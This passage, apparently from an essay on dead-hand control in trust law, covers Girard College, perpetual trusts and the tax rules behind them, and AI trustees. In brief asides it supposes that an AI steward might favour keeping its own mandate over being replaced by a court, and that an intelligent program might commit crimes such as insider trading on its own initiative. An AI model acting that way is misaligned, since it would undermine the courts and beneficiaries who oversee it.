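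### Girard College

The merchant and banker Stephen Girard died in Philadelphia in December 1831 and left most of his estate of about $7 million to the city in trust, mainly for a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. His will required that boys enter between the ages of six and ten, that a ten-foot wall surround the grounds, and that no clergyman set foot inside. His relatives contested the will, but the United States Supreme Court upheld it in 1844, and Girard College opened in 1848.

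In 1954 the city board that ran the school turned away black applicants. The Pennsylvania courts sided with the board, reasoning that Girard could choose whom to help and that the city was acting only as his trustee. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in April 1957. It held that the board was a state agency even when acting as a trustee, so the Fourteenth Amendment forbade it to exclude boys because of their race.

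The judgment left two terms of the will in conflict, because Girard wanted the city to run the school and the school to admit only white boys. The Pennsylvania court that supervised the trust kept the racial rule and replaced the city board with private citizens. The state's highest court approved this in 1958, reasoning that Girard had cared more about which boys the school helped than about who managed it, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to step in.

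Cy-près was of little use to the boys, because Philadelphia still had poor white orphans and the trust still had money for them. Girard's purpose had not failed in the usual sense, and a test of whether a purpose still works can leave an unjust one in place.

Civil rights campaigners picketed the school's wall for seven months in 1965. That December the state, the city and seven black boys sued the new trustees in federal court. The boys won in 1967, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in March 1968. It held that the change of trustees did not make the exclusion private, because a state court had made the change, its effect was to keep black boys out, and the city had been involved with the school for more than a century. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, and the first black pupils arrived in September 1968. The school admitted girls from 1984.

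It took 14 years to end the restriction that one word imposed in Girard's will. The challengers relied on the Constitution because trust law had protected the restriction. If Girard had named private trustees in 1830, the federal courts might have had no ground to intervene in 1957.

### Specific terms and lasting ones

Girard's will and Farrer's deed both illustrate how, in very long trusts, the more specific a settlor's restrictions are, the less durable the trust tends to be. As circumstances change, a precise instruction stops serving the settlor's intention or becomes impossible to administer. A settlor can therefore control a trust in detail for a short time, but will struggle to do so for ever.

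A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that an instruction works only while *k* separate circumstances hold, and that each has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in any year, independently of the others. The chance that the instruction still works after *t* years is

0.995^(*k* × *t*)

If the instruction depends on one circumstance, it has an even chance of lasting 138 years, but if it depends on five, that falls to 28 years. Franklin's loans depended on apprentices, people willing to guarantee the loans, officials willing to work unpaid, and a town where £60 could set up a business. His broader wish to give money to the two cities depended only on the cities still existing, and the trustees carried it out in the 1990s.

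Simmons (2018), in *A Will for Willa Cather*, describes writers and musicians who tried to control the use of their work after their deaths. The novelist Cather wanted to restrict the use of her private letters, but her successors disregarded her wishes. Simmons explains that American courts look more closely at such restrictions in private gifts than in charitable ones. Charities get more leeway partly because some donors would not give at all if they could not attach conditions.

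However, Girard's racial rule was very specific, and his trustees enforced it for 120 years. The model also predicts this if *k* counts the conditions an instruction depends on instead of the words in the will. A fund that lends to apprentices needs apprentices, but the trustees only had to keep refusing black pupils. Changes in the city didn't make that harder, although many people came to think it wrong. So the paradox applies mainly to instructions to do something, while an instruction to prevent something can be both narrow and durable.

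The ban on heritable gene changes in the 2030 example is an instruction of that second kind. Medicine could advance a long way without making the ban any harder for a capable AI to enforce, so its opponents could not expect it to collapse as Franklin's loan scheme did. A capable steward might also keep carrying out a complicated positive instruction long after a human trustee would have given up, which would weaken the paradox further.

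### Who can ask, and who can overrule

The tools differ mainly in who begins the process and who has the last word.

| Tool | Who can start it | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cy-près | Trustees or the Attorney General | Court or Charity Commission | The purpose has failed or no longer suits |
| Change of administrative terms | Usually the trustees | Court | The change is expedient |
| *Saunders v Vautier* | All the beneficiaries | The beneficiaries | All are capable adults and agree |
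| Early ending in most American states | All the beneficiaries | Court | No material purpose of the settlor remains |
| Decanting | The trustee | The trustee, unless a court stops him | He has a power to pay out capital and uses it properly |
| Trust protector | The protector | The protector | Whatever the settlor wrote |

Every tool for changing or ending a trust depends on someone outside the trusteeship who can overrule the trustee. Even when beneficiaries end a trust by agreement, they rely on a court to make an unwilling trustee hand over the money. Decanting comes closest to an exception, but the Bermuda family would have lost everything if no court could have reversed the decanting.

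Somebody must also have standing, the legal right to bring the matter before that authority. A person who dislikes how a charity spends its money usually has none, so the public depends on the Attorney General to act. A failing trust can therefore go unchanged for a long time. For 90 years nobody asked a court to redirect the National Fund, which had no beneficiaries to complain to its trustees. The black applicants to Girard College had standing because the school had rejected them personally, but Philadelphians who only objected to the rule could picket and not sue.

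The trustee may have its own reasons for keeping things as they are. Zedra earned fees from running the National Fund, and when it wanted to use the fund's money to appeal, the Attorney General argued that this was a conflict of interest. Zacaroli (2023), in *H.M. Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited*, did not need to decide the point. He held that it was for the court to decide whether an appeal was in the trust's interests, and that Zedra's own opinion was "neither here nor there". He let the appeal go ahead but allowed only £25,000 more for the application for permission, although Zedra had wanted about £53,000.

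An AI steward could have a similar bias even without fees, since it could hardly carry out its mandate after a court had replaced it. A judge would also find the steward's opinion harder to dismiss as irrelevant. In the National Fund case, the two sides hired separate economists, who agreed that the original plan had become hopeless. If the steward understood the question far better than any human expert, the court might have to rely on the steward's own advice about whether to overrule the steward. A donor could reduce this risk by paying for a second AI from a different developer to advise the court, and by giving a named person the right to bring the case.

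## The spread of perpetual family trusts

Charities may last for ever, but in exchange they must benefit the public, and courts can change their purposes. Since 1986 more than half of the American states have let private family trusts last for ever, or for several centuries, without either condition. The main cause was a tax exemption that Congress wrote with no time limit.

### Why the tax rewards trusts that never end

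The federal estate tax, which dates from 1916, falls on property that a person can pass on at death. For seventy years lawyers used successive life interests to avoid it. If the brewery widow had been American, she could have left her shares in a trust that paid income to her son for life, then to her granddaughter for life, and then gave the shares to the granddaughter's children. Her estate would have paid the tax, but nobody would have paid it when the son or the granddaughter died, because a right to income for life leaves nothing to pass on.

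In 1986 Congress closed this gap with the generation-skipping transfer tax. Roughly, when a trust fund passes to a new generation without estate tax being due, this tax applies instead, at the top estate tax rate, now 40 per cent. Congress also gave each person an exemption, at first $1 million. Money that a settlor puts into a trust under the exemption stays free of both taxes for as long as it remains there, however much it grows. Congress relied on the states to limit how long a trust could last, since all but three still had some version of the rule against perpetuities.

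The exemption becomes more valuable with every generation. Suppose a fund grows at a rate *g* for *t* years, while a tax at rate *r* takes its share *n* times. Each dollar becomes

(1 + *g*)^*t* × (1 − *r*)^*n*

Only the first factor applies to an exempt fund, so ending the trust never saves tax. At a 40 per cent tax rate, the exempt fund is 1.7 times as large as the taxed fund after one generation, 7.7 times after four and about 60 times after eight.

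Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, repeat an example from a lawyer's guide to Delaware trusts. If $1 million grows at 5 per cent a year for a century, the fund reaches $10.4 million if the tax applies every 25 years, or $131.5 million if it is exempt. They are sceptical of the assumptions, with good reason. Like Franklin's forecast, which used the same multiplier, the example works only if nobody spends anything for a hundred years.

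The exemption also discourages families from taking capital out of a trust. Many perpetual trusts let a beneficiary give a share of the capital to his or her own children, but Waggoner points out that money paid out this way loses its protection from tax. He quotes one of the lawyers behind the movement, who compared a trust to a tube of toothpaste, easy to empty and very hard to refill. A descendant in 2150 who thinks the trust has outlived its use may still keep it going, because ending it could cost the next generation 40 per cent of the money.

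Congress has greatly increased the exemption, which was $5.34 million a person in 2014 and $12.92 million in 2023. In July 2025 it raised the figure to $15 million starting in 2026, or $30 million for a married couple, and again set no time limit. A settlor can shelter more than the exempt amount by using the exempt money to buy life insurance, since the payout is exempt too.

### How the states competed

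Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had dropped the rule against perpetuities before 1986, for reasons unrelated to this tax, and very few people seem to have created perpetual trusts there. Once lawyers understood the new exemption, the three states could use their lack of a rule to attract trust business.

Delaware responded in 1995. In 1986 its banks and trust companies already held 2 per cent of the trust money that federal regulators tracked, though the state had only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the country's people. According to the official summary of the 1995 bill, the three other states had gained "a competitive advantage over Delaware in attracting assets held in trusts". The summary did not discuss whether limits on dead-hand control were a good idea. New Jersey repealed its rule in 1999 so that its banks could offer the same trusts as banks elsewhere. By the end of 2005, 21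 states allowed perpetual trusts or something close to them.

States can compete for trusts because a settlor need not live in the state whose law she chooses. A New Yorker can write that South Dakota law governs her trust, appoint a trust company there and give it custody of the assets. Dukeminier and Krier, in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, describe a South Dakota company that let clients keep their own lawyers and investment managers at home while it kept the books and carried out the trades. This would have been little use to a seventeenth-century landowner, whose land could not be moved, but shares and bonds can be transferred in an afternoon. Even if New York kept its rule, its richest residents could avoid it with some paperwork.

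Dukeminier and Krier put some of the blame for the spread of perpetual trusts on the American uniform statute of 1986, which offered a flat 90 years as an alternative to lives in being. The old period rested on the idea that a father could judge the living members of his family, so the law let him control property for about as long as they lived. Ninety years looked arbitrary, and legislators could easily replace it with a larger number. In Florida the banks wanted no limit, some people suggested a thousand years, and the legislature settled on 360. Adam Hirsch, whose theory of the dead hand with Wang appears above, told Dukeminier he was quite certain the choice was arbitrary, and one story was that legislators had simply multiplied 90 by four.

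This explanation fits Florida well but accounts for little elsewhere. Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Missouri, Ohio and Rhode Island abandoned the rule without having adopted the uniform statute. Waggoner, who drafted the statute, says it was spreading until the tax exemption reversed its progress, and the dates seem to support him.

### Which states allow it

Waggoner listed the states that allowed perpetual or centuries-long trusts in 2014.

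| Longest family trust in 2014 | Where |
|---|---|
| No limit | Alaska, Idaho, South Dakota, Nebraska, Missouri, Wisconsin, Illinois, Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina, Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and the District of Columbia |
| 1,000 years | Colorado, Utah, Wyoming |
| 500 years | Arizona |
| 365 years | Nevada |
| 360 years | Alabama, Florida, Tennessee |

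Georgia has since extended its limit to 360 years (2018), Connecticut to 800 (2020) and Texas to 300 (2021), while Florida raised its limit from 360 years to 1,000 in 2022. At least 30 states and the District of Columbia now allow perpetual or very long trusts. Some states lift the limit only if the trustee has power to sell the assets, others only if the settlor asks for this in the trust document, and Delaware still limits trusts of land to 110 years.

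### How much money moved

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach made the first attempt to measure the effect of these repeals. No public register of trusts exists, but banks and trust companies must report their trust holdings to federal regulators every year. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the reports from 1985 to 2003, counting personal trusts and leaving out pensions and commercial trusts. In a difference-in-differences analysis, they compared the change in a state's trust assets after repeal with the change over the same years in states that had kept the rule, and adjusted for other legal and economic changes.

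They estimated that repeal raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 per cent, and its average account by about $200,000. In 2003 the average state had about $19 billion in trust assets and an average account of about $1 million. Seventeen states had repealed the rule by then, so roughly $100 billion had moved to them, about a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports. They caution that the $100 billion figure is only a point estimate.

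Another of their results makes it less likely that the states that repealed the rule were attracting more trust money anyway. Repeal brought no visible increase to states that taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere. A general boom in trust business would probably have reached those states too, whereas clients who had moved their money to avoid one tax would naturally avoid another. Practising lawyers likewise told Dukeminier and Krier that South Dakota had done far better than Idaho and Wisconsin because it has no income tax.

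The reports did not identify which trusts were perpetual, so the $100 billion is not a measure of perpetual trusts. It includes other money that rich clients often move to the same trustee when they set up an exempt trust, and it leaves out trusts held by the private trust companies of some very rich families, which do not report to federal regulators. The figure is also more than twenty years old. Cronan reports that South Dakota alone had more than $367 billion in trusts at the end of 2020, or over $400,000 per resident.

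In a companion study, *Perpetuities or Tax*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2005) tested whether the tax had created the demand. In reports from 1969 to 1984, they found that the states without the rule had gained no extra trust business. This evidence is weaker, since only three states had repealed the rule and the older reports have more gaps. But it is hard to explain if many settlors had wanted to control their families for centuries.

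The law professor Joshua Tate believes that many settlors do want lasting control for its own sake. The disagreement matters for existing trusts because a court that rewrites outdated terms is probably doing what the settlor would have wished if she only wanted to save tax, but is defeating her purpose if she wanted control. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that some settlors want control, and that perpetual trusts might stay popular without the tax now that lawyers have standard forms for them.

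Even the tax motive is odd. The old rule already allowed a trust to last through the lives of any grandchildren alive at the start, so the first people to gain from its repeal would be great-great-grandchildren. They share about 6 per cent of the settlor's genes, and she will probably never meet them. A settlor who cares mainly about people she knows has little reason to pay for a longer trust. The likeliest explanation is that she chose South Dakota for its lack of income tax or because a bank recommended it, and got the extra centuries at almost no added cost.

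### Who gained from the repeals

Trust companies had the clearest gain, because they collect fees for as long as a trust lasts. If they charged half of 1 per cent a year, they would earn $500 million annually on $100 billion of trust assets. The New Jersey Bankers Association sponsored that state's bill, and banks and lawyers in Connecticut complained for years that clients were setting up their trusts elsewhere.

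State treasuries gained much less. No state charges a fee for creating a private trust, and the states that attracted the most trust money did so by not taxing it. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach conclude that states compete because local banks and lawyers lobby for the business, even when the state treasury gets almost nothing directly. The repeals in Idaho and Wisconsin brought in little money. Later repeals were partly defensive, because a state that kept its rule could expect to lose trusts to its neighbours.

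The same pressure could affect AI stewards, if developers or states tried to win customers by offering ever longer mandates.

The federal government will bear the main cost, but probably not until late this century, because a trust that would have been legal under the old rule costs it nothing extra until the old deadline passes. Waggoner thinks this delay is why Congress has done so little about a mistake it has known of since at least 2005. The Treasury under President Obama repeatedly proposed ending the exemption 90 years after a trust began, and under President Biden it proposed a limit based on generations, but Congress enacted neither. According to Kraning's *Trust the Process* (2025), South Dakota's dominance has also raised concerns about secrecy.

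### The American Law Institute's case

In 2010 the American Law Institute voted unanimously against perpetual trusts. Waggoner, who drafted the Institute's new rule, argues against them by describing what one would look like after a few centuries.

The usual perpetual trust lets the trustee pay any living descendant of the settlor. Waggoner assumes that every descendant has two children, that generations are 25 years apart and that three of them are alive at once. The number of beneficiaries *t* years after the settlor's death is then

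7 × 2^(*t* ÷ 25)

A settlor might have about 450 descendants after 150 years, 7,000 after 250 and 115,000 after 350. By then they would share no more of the settlor's genes than strangers do. If Samuel Hinckley, who died in Massachusetts in 1662, had set up a perpetual trust for his descendants, the beneficiaries today would include Barack Obama and the Bush family, and any beneficiary could sue the trustee.

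If the number of descendants doubles every 25 years, it grows at about 2.8 per cent a year, so the fund must grow by that much after inflation, fees and payments, or each descendant's share will shrink. Real families would be somewhat smaller than the formula suggests, since distant cousins would sometimes marry without knowing they were related. A trustee could also split the fund among branches of the family.

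Waggoner adds that the trust document will become obsolete. A lawyer writing in 1650 could not have provided for adopted children, because English law had no adoption until 1926, and today's definitions of a descendant may be just as outdated by 2400. Banks also merge and fail, so the settlor cannot know who will manage the fund.

These arguments show that a perpetual trust would probably be foolish to set up, but they are weaker as reasons to forbid one. Hirsch and Wang thought that a trust fixing only the group who may benefit could safely last forever, provided a court could end it once it became uneconomic. Decanting also lets many trustees replace outdated terms. But a trustee who is paid every year has little reason to start winding up a trust, and the law professor Mark Ascher predicts that in the end the only real beneficiaries will be trustees and lawyers.

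A better argument for a deadline comes from a rule that Sitkoff and Schanzenbach mention in a footnote. Once the perpetuity period ends and everyone with a claim is known, the beneficiaries can agree to end the trust, and the settlor cannot prevent it. In the many American states that followed *Claflin v. Claflin*, beneficiaries often had no other way to override a settlor's wishes by agreement. Repealing the rule against perpetuities therefore removed the date after which living beneficiaries could agree to end the trust.

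The Institute's proposed rule would restore a time limit, letting a trust last for the lives of the settlor and any beneficiaries up to two generations younger. If the brewery widow had left a fund for all her descendants for ever, the period would last until the death of her last surviving grandchild, including any born after she died. A court would then change the terms to end the trust, usually by dividing the money among her living descendants. If she had set an age for receiving shares, the trustee could hold a younger descendant's share until that age, but not past 30.

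Unlike the common-law rule, this one limits how long the trust itself may last. Waggoner expects the new period to average about the same length as the old one, roughly a century at most. Courts and legislatures don't have to follow the Institute, and most statutes passed since 2010 have instead allowed trusts to last longer.

### The constitutional objection

Some of the new statutes may be invalid under state constitutions. In 1776 North Carolina adopted a declaration that "perpetuities and monopolies are contrary to the genius of a free State" (quoted in Legal History Blog, *Tate on the Problem of Perpetuities in Revolutionary North Carolina*, 2014), and other states copied it. In *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014) count nine state constitutions that ban perpetuities, five of them in states with statutes that purport to allow perpetual trusts. Texas, which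 has such a ban, has since changed its limit on trusts to 300 years.

Horowitz and Sitkoff base their argument on what "perpetuity" meant to the people who wrote the bans. They conclude that the drafters meant to prohibit the entail, or fee tail, and anything that did the same job. A perpetual trust does that job with shares and bonds, so in their view the bans prohibit it. They also ask whether courts in these states may give effect to a perpetual trust set up in another state.

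Arizona's attorney general reached a similar conclusion in Opinion I18-006 of July 2018. According to a summary on a legal website, Ezel's *Are Arizona's 500-year wait-and-see period and the perpetual-trust exception* (2018), he thought that the 500-year period and a separate exception for perpetual trusts were both probably unconstitutional. In his view, the framers of the state's constitution had the common-law period in mind, and 500 years is far longer. He added that the constitution separately bans entailments and that a perpetual trust works like one. Courts do not have to follow an attorney general's opinion.

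In 2010 the North Carolina Court of Appeals went the other way and upheld that state's statute in *Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Co. v. Benson*. It read the constitution as forbidding only arrangements that stop property from being sold, which a trust does not do if the trustee has a power of sale. This reading makes sense if the drafters were worried about land leaving the market, but it is less convincing if they were worried about families staying rich for ever, because a family that sells a farm and buys shares with the proceeds is still rich.

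Few people have a reason to bring such a case. The trustee wants to keep the trust, the settlor is often dead, and the heirs who might gain from striking it down could lose the tax exemption.

### Why nobody objected

Dobris argues in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* that people have stopped seeing the harm they once saw in perpetual wealth. In his account, Americans no longer mind the rich very much, they like large pools of capital and do not want to break them up, and they see some virtue in things that last for ever. He had offered a blunter explanation in 1998, writing that "when the bankers want something, they get it".

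The second explanation seems better supported. Nevada's constitution bans perpetuities, and in 2002 voters refused the legislature's request to change it. By late 2005 the legislature had allowed trusts of 365 years anyway. In other states there was little or no debate about the merits of the rule, and most people had probably never heard of it. Dobris may be right about why no public campaign formed to save the rule, but the lack of a campaign is weak evidence that the public had decided it was unnecessary.

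### Does repeal show that the limit was unnecessary?

Dukeminier and Krier criticize how the repeals happened but admit that the rule may already have been outmoded by 1986. Hardly anyone would have campaigned against such an obscure doctrine, especially to benefit a few rich families who could already set up perpetual trusts in South Dakota. The tax then gave banks and lawyers a reason to campaign for repeal. On this account, legislatures were right to repeal the rule, though they did so for the wrong reason.

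That is possible, but the repeals are poor evidence for it. The apparent agreement of thirty states would be stronger evidence if they had studied the question separately. But once a few states had repealed the rule, the others could no longer stop their own residents from setting up perpetual trusts. They could only decide whether local firms would manage them, so a legislator who strongly disapproved of dead-hand control might still have voted for repeal.

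Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's finding about the years before 1986 can be used to argue for or against repeal. If few settlors wanted perpetual trusts, the rule restricted few people and repealing it did little for anyone's freedom. But its supporters can then hardly claim that it was preventing many such trusts. Shepard's complaint that the rule is the wrong tool for modern problems is a better reason for replacing it than the number of states that have dropped it.

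Experience cannot settle the question either, because the perpetual trusts that settlors created in response to the 1986 tax are at most about forty years old. So far they have only paid the settlors' children and grandchildren, which a long trust could also do under the old law. Even the uniform statute gave a doubtful gift 90 years to vest, and the trusts that lawyers wrote in South Dakota in the late 1980s will not be that old until the late 2070s. Boston's managers made their last loan to an apprentice 95 years after Franklin's money arrived, and no perpetual trust from this wave will reach that age before 2081.

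## AI as trustee for a dead person's property

A perpetual trust passes from trustee to trustee as banks merge and solicitors retire, and each new trustee reads the founder's instructions a little differently from the last. A computer program that never retired would remove that source of change. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992), an American law professor, asked whether such a program could serve as a trustee. He put the question in legal terms because philosophers can argue indefinitely about whether a machine really understands anything, while a judge would want to know how the answer affects the trust.

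### Solum's thought experiment

Solum imagined AI replacing human trustees in three stages. At first a program does the routine work for many simple trusts, such as trading shares, paying beneficiaries and filing tax returns, while a human trustee checks its work and makes the final decisions. Later the programs become better investors than people, and settlors start ordering their trustees to follow the program's advice. One person can then look after tens of thousands of trusts, signing what the program prepares and spending almost no time on each. In the last stage a settlor leaves out the human trustee to save the fee or avoid the risk of theft.

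One objection is that a program can't take responsibility. A trustee who loses money through carelessness must repay it, and one who steals it can go to prison. Solum thought insurance could cover careless losses, perhaps more cheaply than for a person. Insurers may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, but he saw no need to deter a program that was incapable of stealing. He admitted that this answer works only if the purpose of punishment is to deter. Anyone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer would have to explain what a program could deserve, though a similar question arises for companies, which can already be trustees.

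The answer about stealing fits a simple program much better than an intelligent one. Solum conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent program might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by getting inside information from other programs.

Solum also considered whether a program could exercise judgement. If a will told the trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds and a revolution made them worthless, a court would tell a human trustee to stop, but Solum pictured a program buying more because the price was low. A trustee must also be fair between a beneficiary who suddenly needs more income and the people who will later receive the capital, and must decide when to settle a lawsuit. The will's drafter could provide for some of these situations, and the terms could replace the program with a person when trouble arises, but that works only if the program can detect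 the trouble. Otherwise it would need to handle new situations about as well as people do, which Solum did not expect soon.

That objection is much weaker than it used to be. Current chatbots can explain why a trustee should stop buying the bonds of a government that has fallen. It is much less certain that one could run a trust unsupervised for decades, since no model has existed long enough to test this.

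Solum noted that the law has no separate class of trustee for easy trusts, so an AI would have to be good enough for trusts in general. The law could create a limited class, with a person in reserve. Solum argued that the AI would still be the real trustee. He compared it to a friend who runs a trust for someone's children on the understanding that a new trustee will take over if there is a lawsuit. If no lawsuit comes, the friend was the trustee throughout. This argument is convincing when the reserve is only for emergencies, but less so when a person can overrule the AI at any time, because then letting its decisions stand is also a decision.

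### What the law allows now

In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, Murphy (2025) says that American law currently seems to rule out an AI trustee. In most states only individuals and certain institutions, such as banks and trust companies, can serve, and nobody can sue software. As a workaround, Murphy, an estate lawyer, suggests that the settlor make a limited liability company the trustee. A human would manage the company, and its operating agreement would require the manager to follow the directions of an AI that the settlor has trained on her emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical cases. This is close to Solum's second stage, except that the AI's directions cover more than investments.

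Murphy presents the human manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors. The manager can protect the family only if the agreement lets him refuse a direction from the AI, in which case the AI's decisions are not final. The arrangement also creates a tax risk, because the fund might count as part of the settlor's taxable estate if she keeps too much control through the AI. That would defeat the main purpose of most perpetual trusts.

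A settlor could also make the AI an adviser or a trust protector. Forty-seven states allow directed trusts, in which someone other than the trustee (the director) controls particular decisions, according to FFI, an organisation for family business advisers. In many of those states, the director need not owe the beneficiaries a trustee's duties, and the trustee is not liable for following the director's instructions.

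Brown explains in *AI and trusteeship* that England's Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees delegate some of their work, but only to a legal person who can bear responsibility for it. A trustee may therefore use AI to keep records or analyse markets, but must make discretionary decisions personally. American law leaves more room for argument. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* points out that the uniform act on trust investments lets trustees delegate to an "agent" but does not define the word.

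Brown also thinks that AI lacks the necessary judgement. He cites a 1987 case about a trust that held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. A man entitled to 46/80 of the shares asked for them. The court refused, because control of the company would have made his part worth more than 46/80 of the total, and the trustees had to sell the shares on the open market instead. Brown believes that such reasoning is beyond current AI. That seems doubtful, since a good model would probably notice the value of a controlling stake if asked to divide the shares fairly. His argument about accountability is stronger. Brown is responding to Anselmo Reyes, who would let AI serve as a trustee assisted by human protectors and would treat programming errors as a matter for contract law. The beneficiaries would still have no trustee to hold to account.

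### Control that does not fade

Until now a settlor's control has faded even where the law let it last, because instructions go out of date and living people decide how to interpret them. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work, American courts readily find that a charitable donor had a general wish to do good, even when this is improbable, and the Uniform Trust Code makes the presumption conclusive after 21 years. In the long run, the reviewer says, a foundation preserves its founder's name but not the founder's vision. Annino (2026) writes in *The Fifth Inheritance* that the dead could leave instructions for family firms but could not keep taking part in decisions, and that AI may change this.

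In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) argues that AI will make dead-hand control worse. He says that large language models, combined with the mass of personal data that technology companies collect, offer people unprecedented control over property and heirs after death. The text of a will is fixed, but a model built from someone's records could answer questions she never considered, and could keep answering as the world changed. Legislatures weakened the old limits on dead-hand control without anticipating that a person's intentions might persist in a machine. Catanzaro predicts a "Necrocracy", in which owners cannot sell property, a few fortunes become enormous, and indifferent machines decide what happens to land and wealth. He wants lawmakers to reconsider weakening or abolishing the rule against perpetuities, and he defends its strict formalism.

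Arbel and Lopez (2025), in *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, report that companies now offer "deadbots" of lost relatives and that film studios have digitally revived dead actors. A chatbot can comfort a mourner just by sounding like the dead person, but an AI trustee would have to be right about choices that person never faced, and nobody could check its answers with them.

An obvious reply to Catanzaro is that this branch of law exists to carry out the wishes of the dead. Sitkoff (2024) says American succession law mostly "facilitates rather than regulates" those wishes, so an AI trustee that interprets them more accurately might look like an improvement. Catanzaro could answer that the principle was tolerable only because nobody could apply it perfectly. The legislators who repealed the rule against perpetuities certainly didn't expect that founders could, in effect, keep responding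 to events after death, although few of them seem to have thought about dead-hand control at all.

His fear that property will become impossible to sell is less persuasive. An AI with a power of sale could sell a farm at any time unless the founder had forbidden it or the AI kept concluding that she would refuse. The loss of autonomy is more serious. Heirs who dislike a founder's instructions have often been able to wait until the instructions stopped making sense, but this might not work with an AI trustee.

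### Trusts that nobody can enforce

A private trust traditionally must have identifiable beneficiaries who can go to court, but American law now makes many exceptions, so some trusts have no heirs to object. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, lists trusts for animals, for frozen human remains and for purposes that are not charitable. She thinks the law most likely also permits a trust to maintain an AI companion for ever. The owner of such a companion, a program that someone talks to as a friend or partner, might want it to keep running after he dies.

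Crawford argues that the law required a beneficiary to make sure that somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee, rather than because of a theory about human flourishing. On her account, purpose trusts developed because the old rule had real limitations, and a trust for an AI companion is the extreme case. Neither a dog nor an AI companion can sue, but the dog will die and the companion need not. If the trustee quietly stopped paying for the companion's servers and kept the money, there might be nobody with a reason to notice.

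A settlor could solve the enforcement problem by paying someone to inspect the trustee's accounts, but Crawford also objects that when the law moves from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out a settlor's wishes, it removes people with rights, gives trustees more discretion and raises questions about who gets the use of wealth. She would rename purpose trusts and subject them to stricter duties, more oversight, a time limit and a cap on how much money they can tie up.

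For AI companions, the time limit would probably matter more than the cap. If a companion costs $2,000 a year to run, rising with prices, and the fund earns 3 per cent a year after inflation, about $67,000 would keep it running for ever. Most caps would allow a fund that small. The trustee would also need the right to run the software, since the company behind it could otherwise retire the model.

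Even a family trust can end up with no one watching over it. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* describes a trust that is, by its account, lawful in several American jurisdictions today. The beneficiaries never receive any information, the terms remove the duty of good faith, and a director who owes the beneficiaries no duties lets an AI platform move the money around without human review. The trust has beneficiaries, but they cannot enforce terms they know nothing about. If Crawford is right about what beneficiaries are for, this trust fails the test almost as badly as a trust for a chatbot.

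### One family in 2180

Suppose a woman who founded a shipping company dies in 2030 and leaves $100 million in trust. Each year the trustee, a company with a human manager, must pay $3 million to whichever of her descendants her AI selects. By 2180, on Waggoner's assumptions about family size, she would have about 450 living descendants. Equal shares would be less than $7,000 each, but the AI could choose thirty people and give them $100,000 each.

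At common law the scheme fails, because no descendant's right vests until the AI picks them, and it might still be picking after the perpetuity period ends. A court would strike out the AI's power for the later years, and perhaps from the beginning. The fund would then go to whoever is next in line under the will, or to the founder's heirs. A royal lives clause could keep the power valid until 2173 at the latest, and the English Act of 2009 could do so until 2155.

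The rule against perpetuities does not depend on who the trustee is, so restoring it, as Catanzaro proposes, would do little to limit an AI that only manages investments. It would most limit an AI that judges the heirs every year, which is the use that intrudes on them most.

In South Dakota, which has no time limit on trusts, the payments continue. A great-great-granddaughter whom the AI has passed over could sue, but she would have to show that the trustee had misused its discretion. The natural standard would be the founder's wishes, and the AI might be the best evidence of them. She could also ask a court to change the terms because of events the founder had not anticipated, but if the AI has already adjusted to those events, the court would have little to correct. The family could not easily agree to end the trust either, since some beneficiaries are not yet born and a court might find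 that letting the AI choose was a material purpose of the trust. An AI that works well could therefore make the trust harder to change than bad drafting would.

This assumes that the AI stays the same for 150 years. In practice someone would have to move it to new hardware and newer models many times, and each move could alter its judgement, deliberately or by accident. Those changes might weaken the founder's control, but they would not give her descendants any, because whoever maintained the software would be making them.

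### Interpreting the founder and consulting the family

The strongest reply to Catanzaro is that an AI able to work out what the founder would want today is less rigid than a fixed text. Murphy gives the example of Beryl Buck, who left a fortune for needy people in one California county. Its value soared after her death, the trustees wanted to spend some of it in other counties, and the courts had to decide what she would have wanted. Murphy suggests they could have asked a model of her. Pulitzer's trustees could likewise have asked a model of him about his failing newspaper.

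This reply is right when the alternative is a fixed text. An AI like Murphy's would probably have let the widow's brother sell the brewery shares, and it would not have spent a century looking for apprentices. Most of the complaint that settlors cannot foresee the future is met because the AI has the facts that the settlor lacked.

It does not answer the complaint that each generation should have its turn. Suppose the shipping founder admired hard work. In 2180 there are few paid jobs, and one descendant spends sixty hours a week caring for her father. The outcome depends on who decides:

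| Who decides | Whose values | Facts of | Result for the carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clause paying only those with full-time jobs | The founder's | 2030 | Nothing |
| The founder's AI | The founder's | 2180 | A payment, because she works hard |
| A vote of the adult descendants | Their own | 2180 | Whatever they think fair |

The carer does well under the AI, but the difference between the last two rows matters for her cousin, who has no job and does not want one. The AI turns him down every year. If everyone else in the family had come to think that idleness was no reason to refuse him money, the AI might understand their view perfectly and still turn him down, because its task is to apply the founder's opinion of idleness, not theirs.

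Someone might reply that the founder would have changed her mind too, but it is unclear which version of her the AI is supposed to imitate. It could predict what the woman who died in 2030 would decide if she learned the facts of 2180 but kept her values. Or it could predict what she would think if she had lived for another 150 years among her descendants. Her records end in 2030 and contain almost no evidence about that, so the answer would come mainly from whoever designed the model. The choice could matter a great deal. In 1954, a model of Stephen Girard as he was in 1831 might well have kept black boys out of his school, while a model of a Girard who had lived through the intervening 123 years might have admitted them, and no record could show which model was faithful to him.

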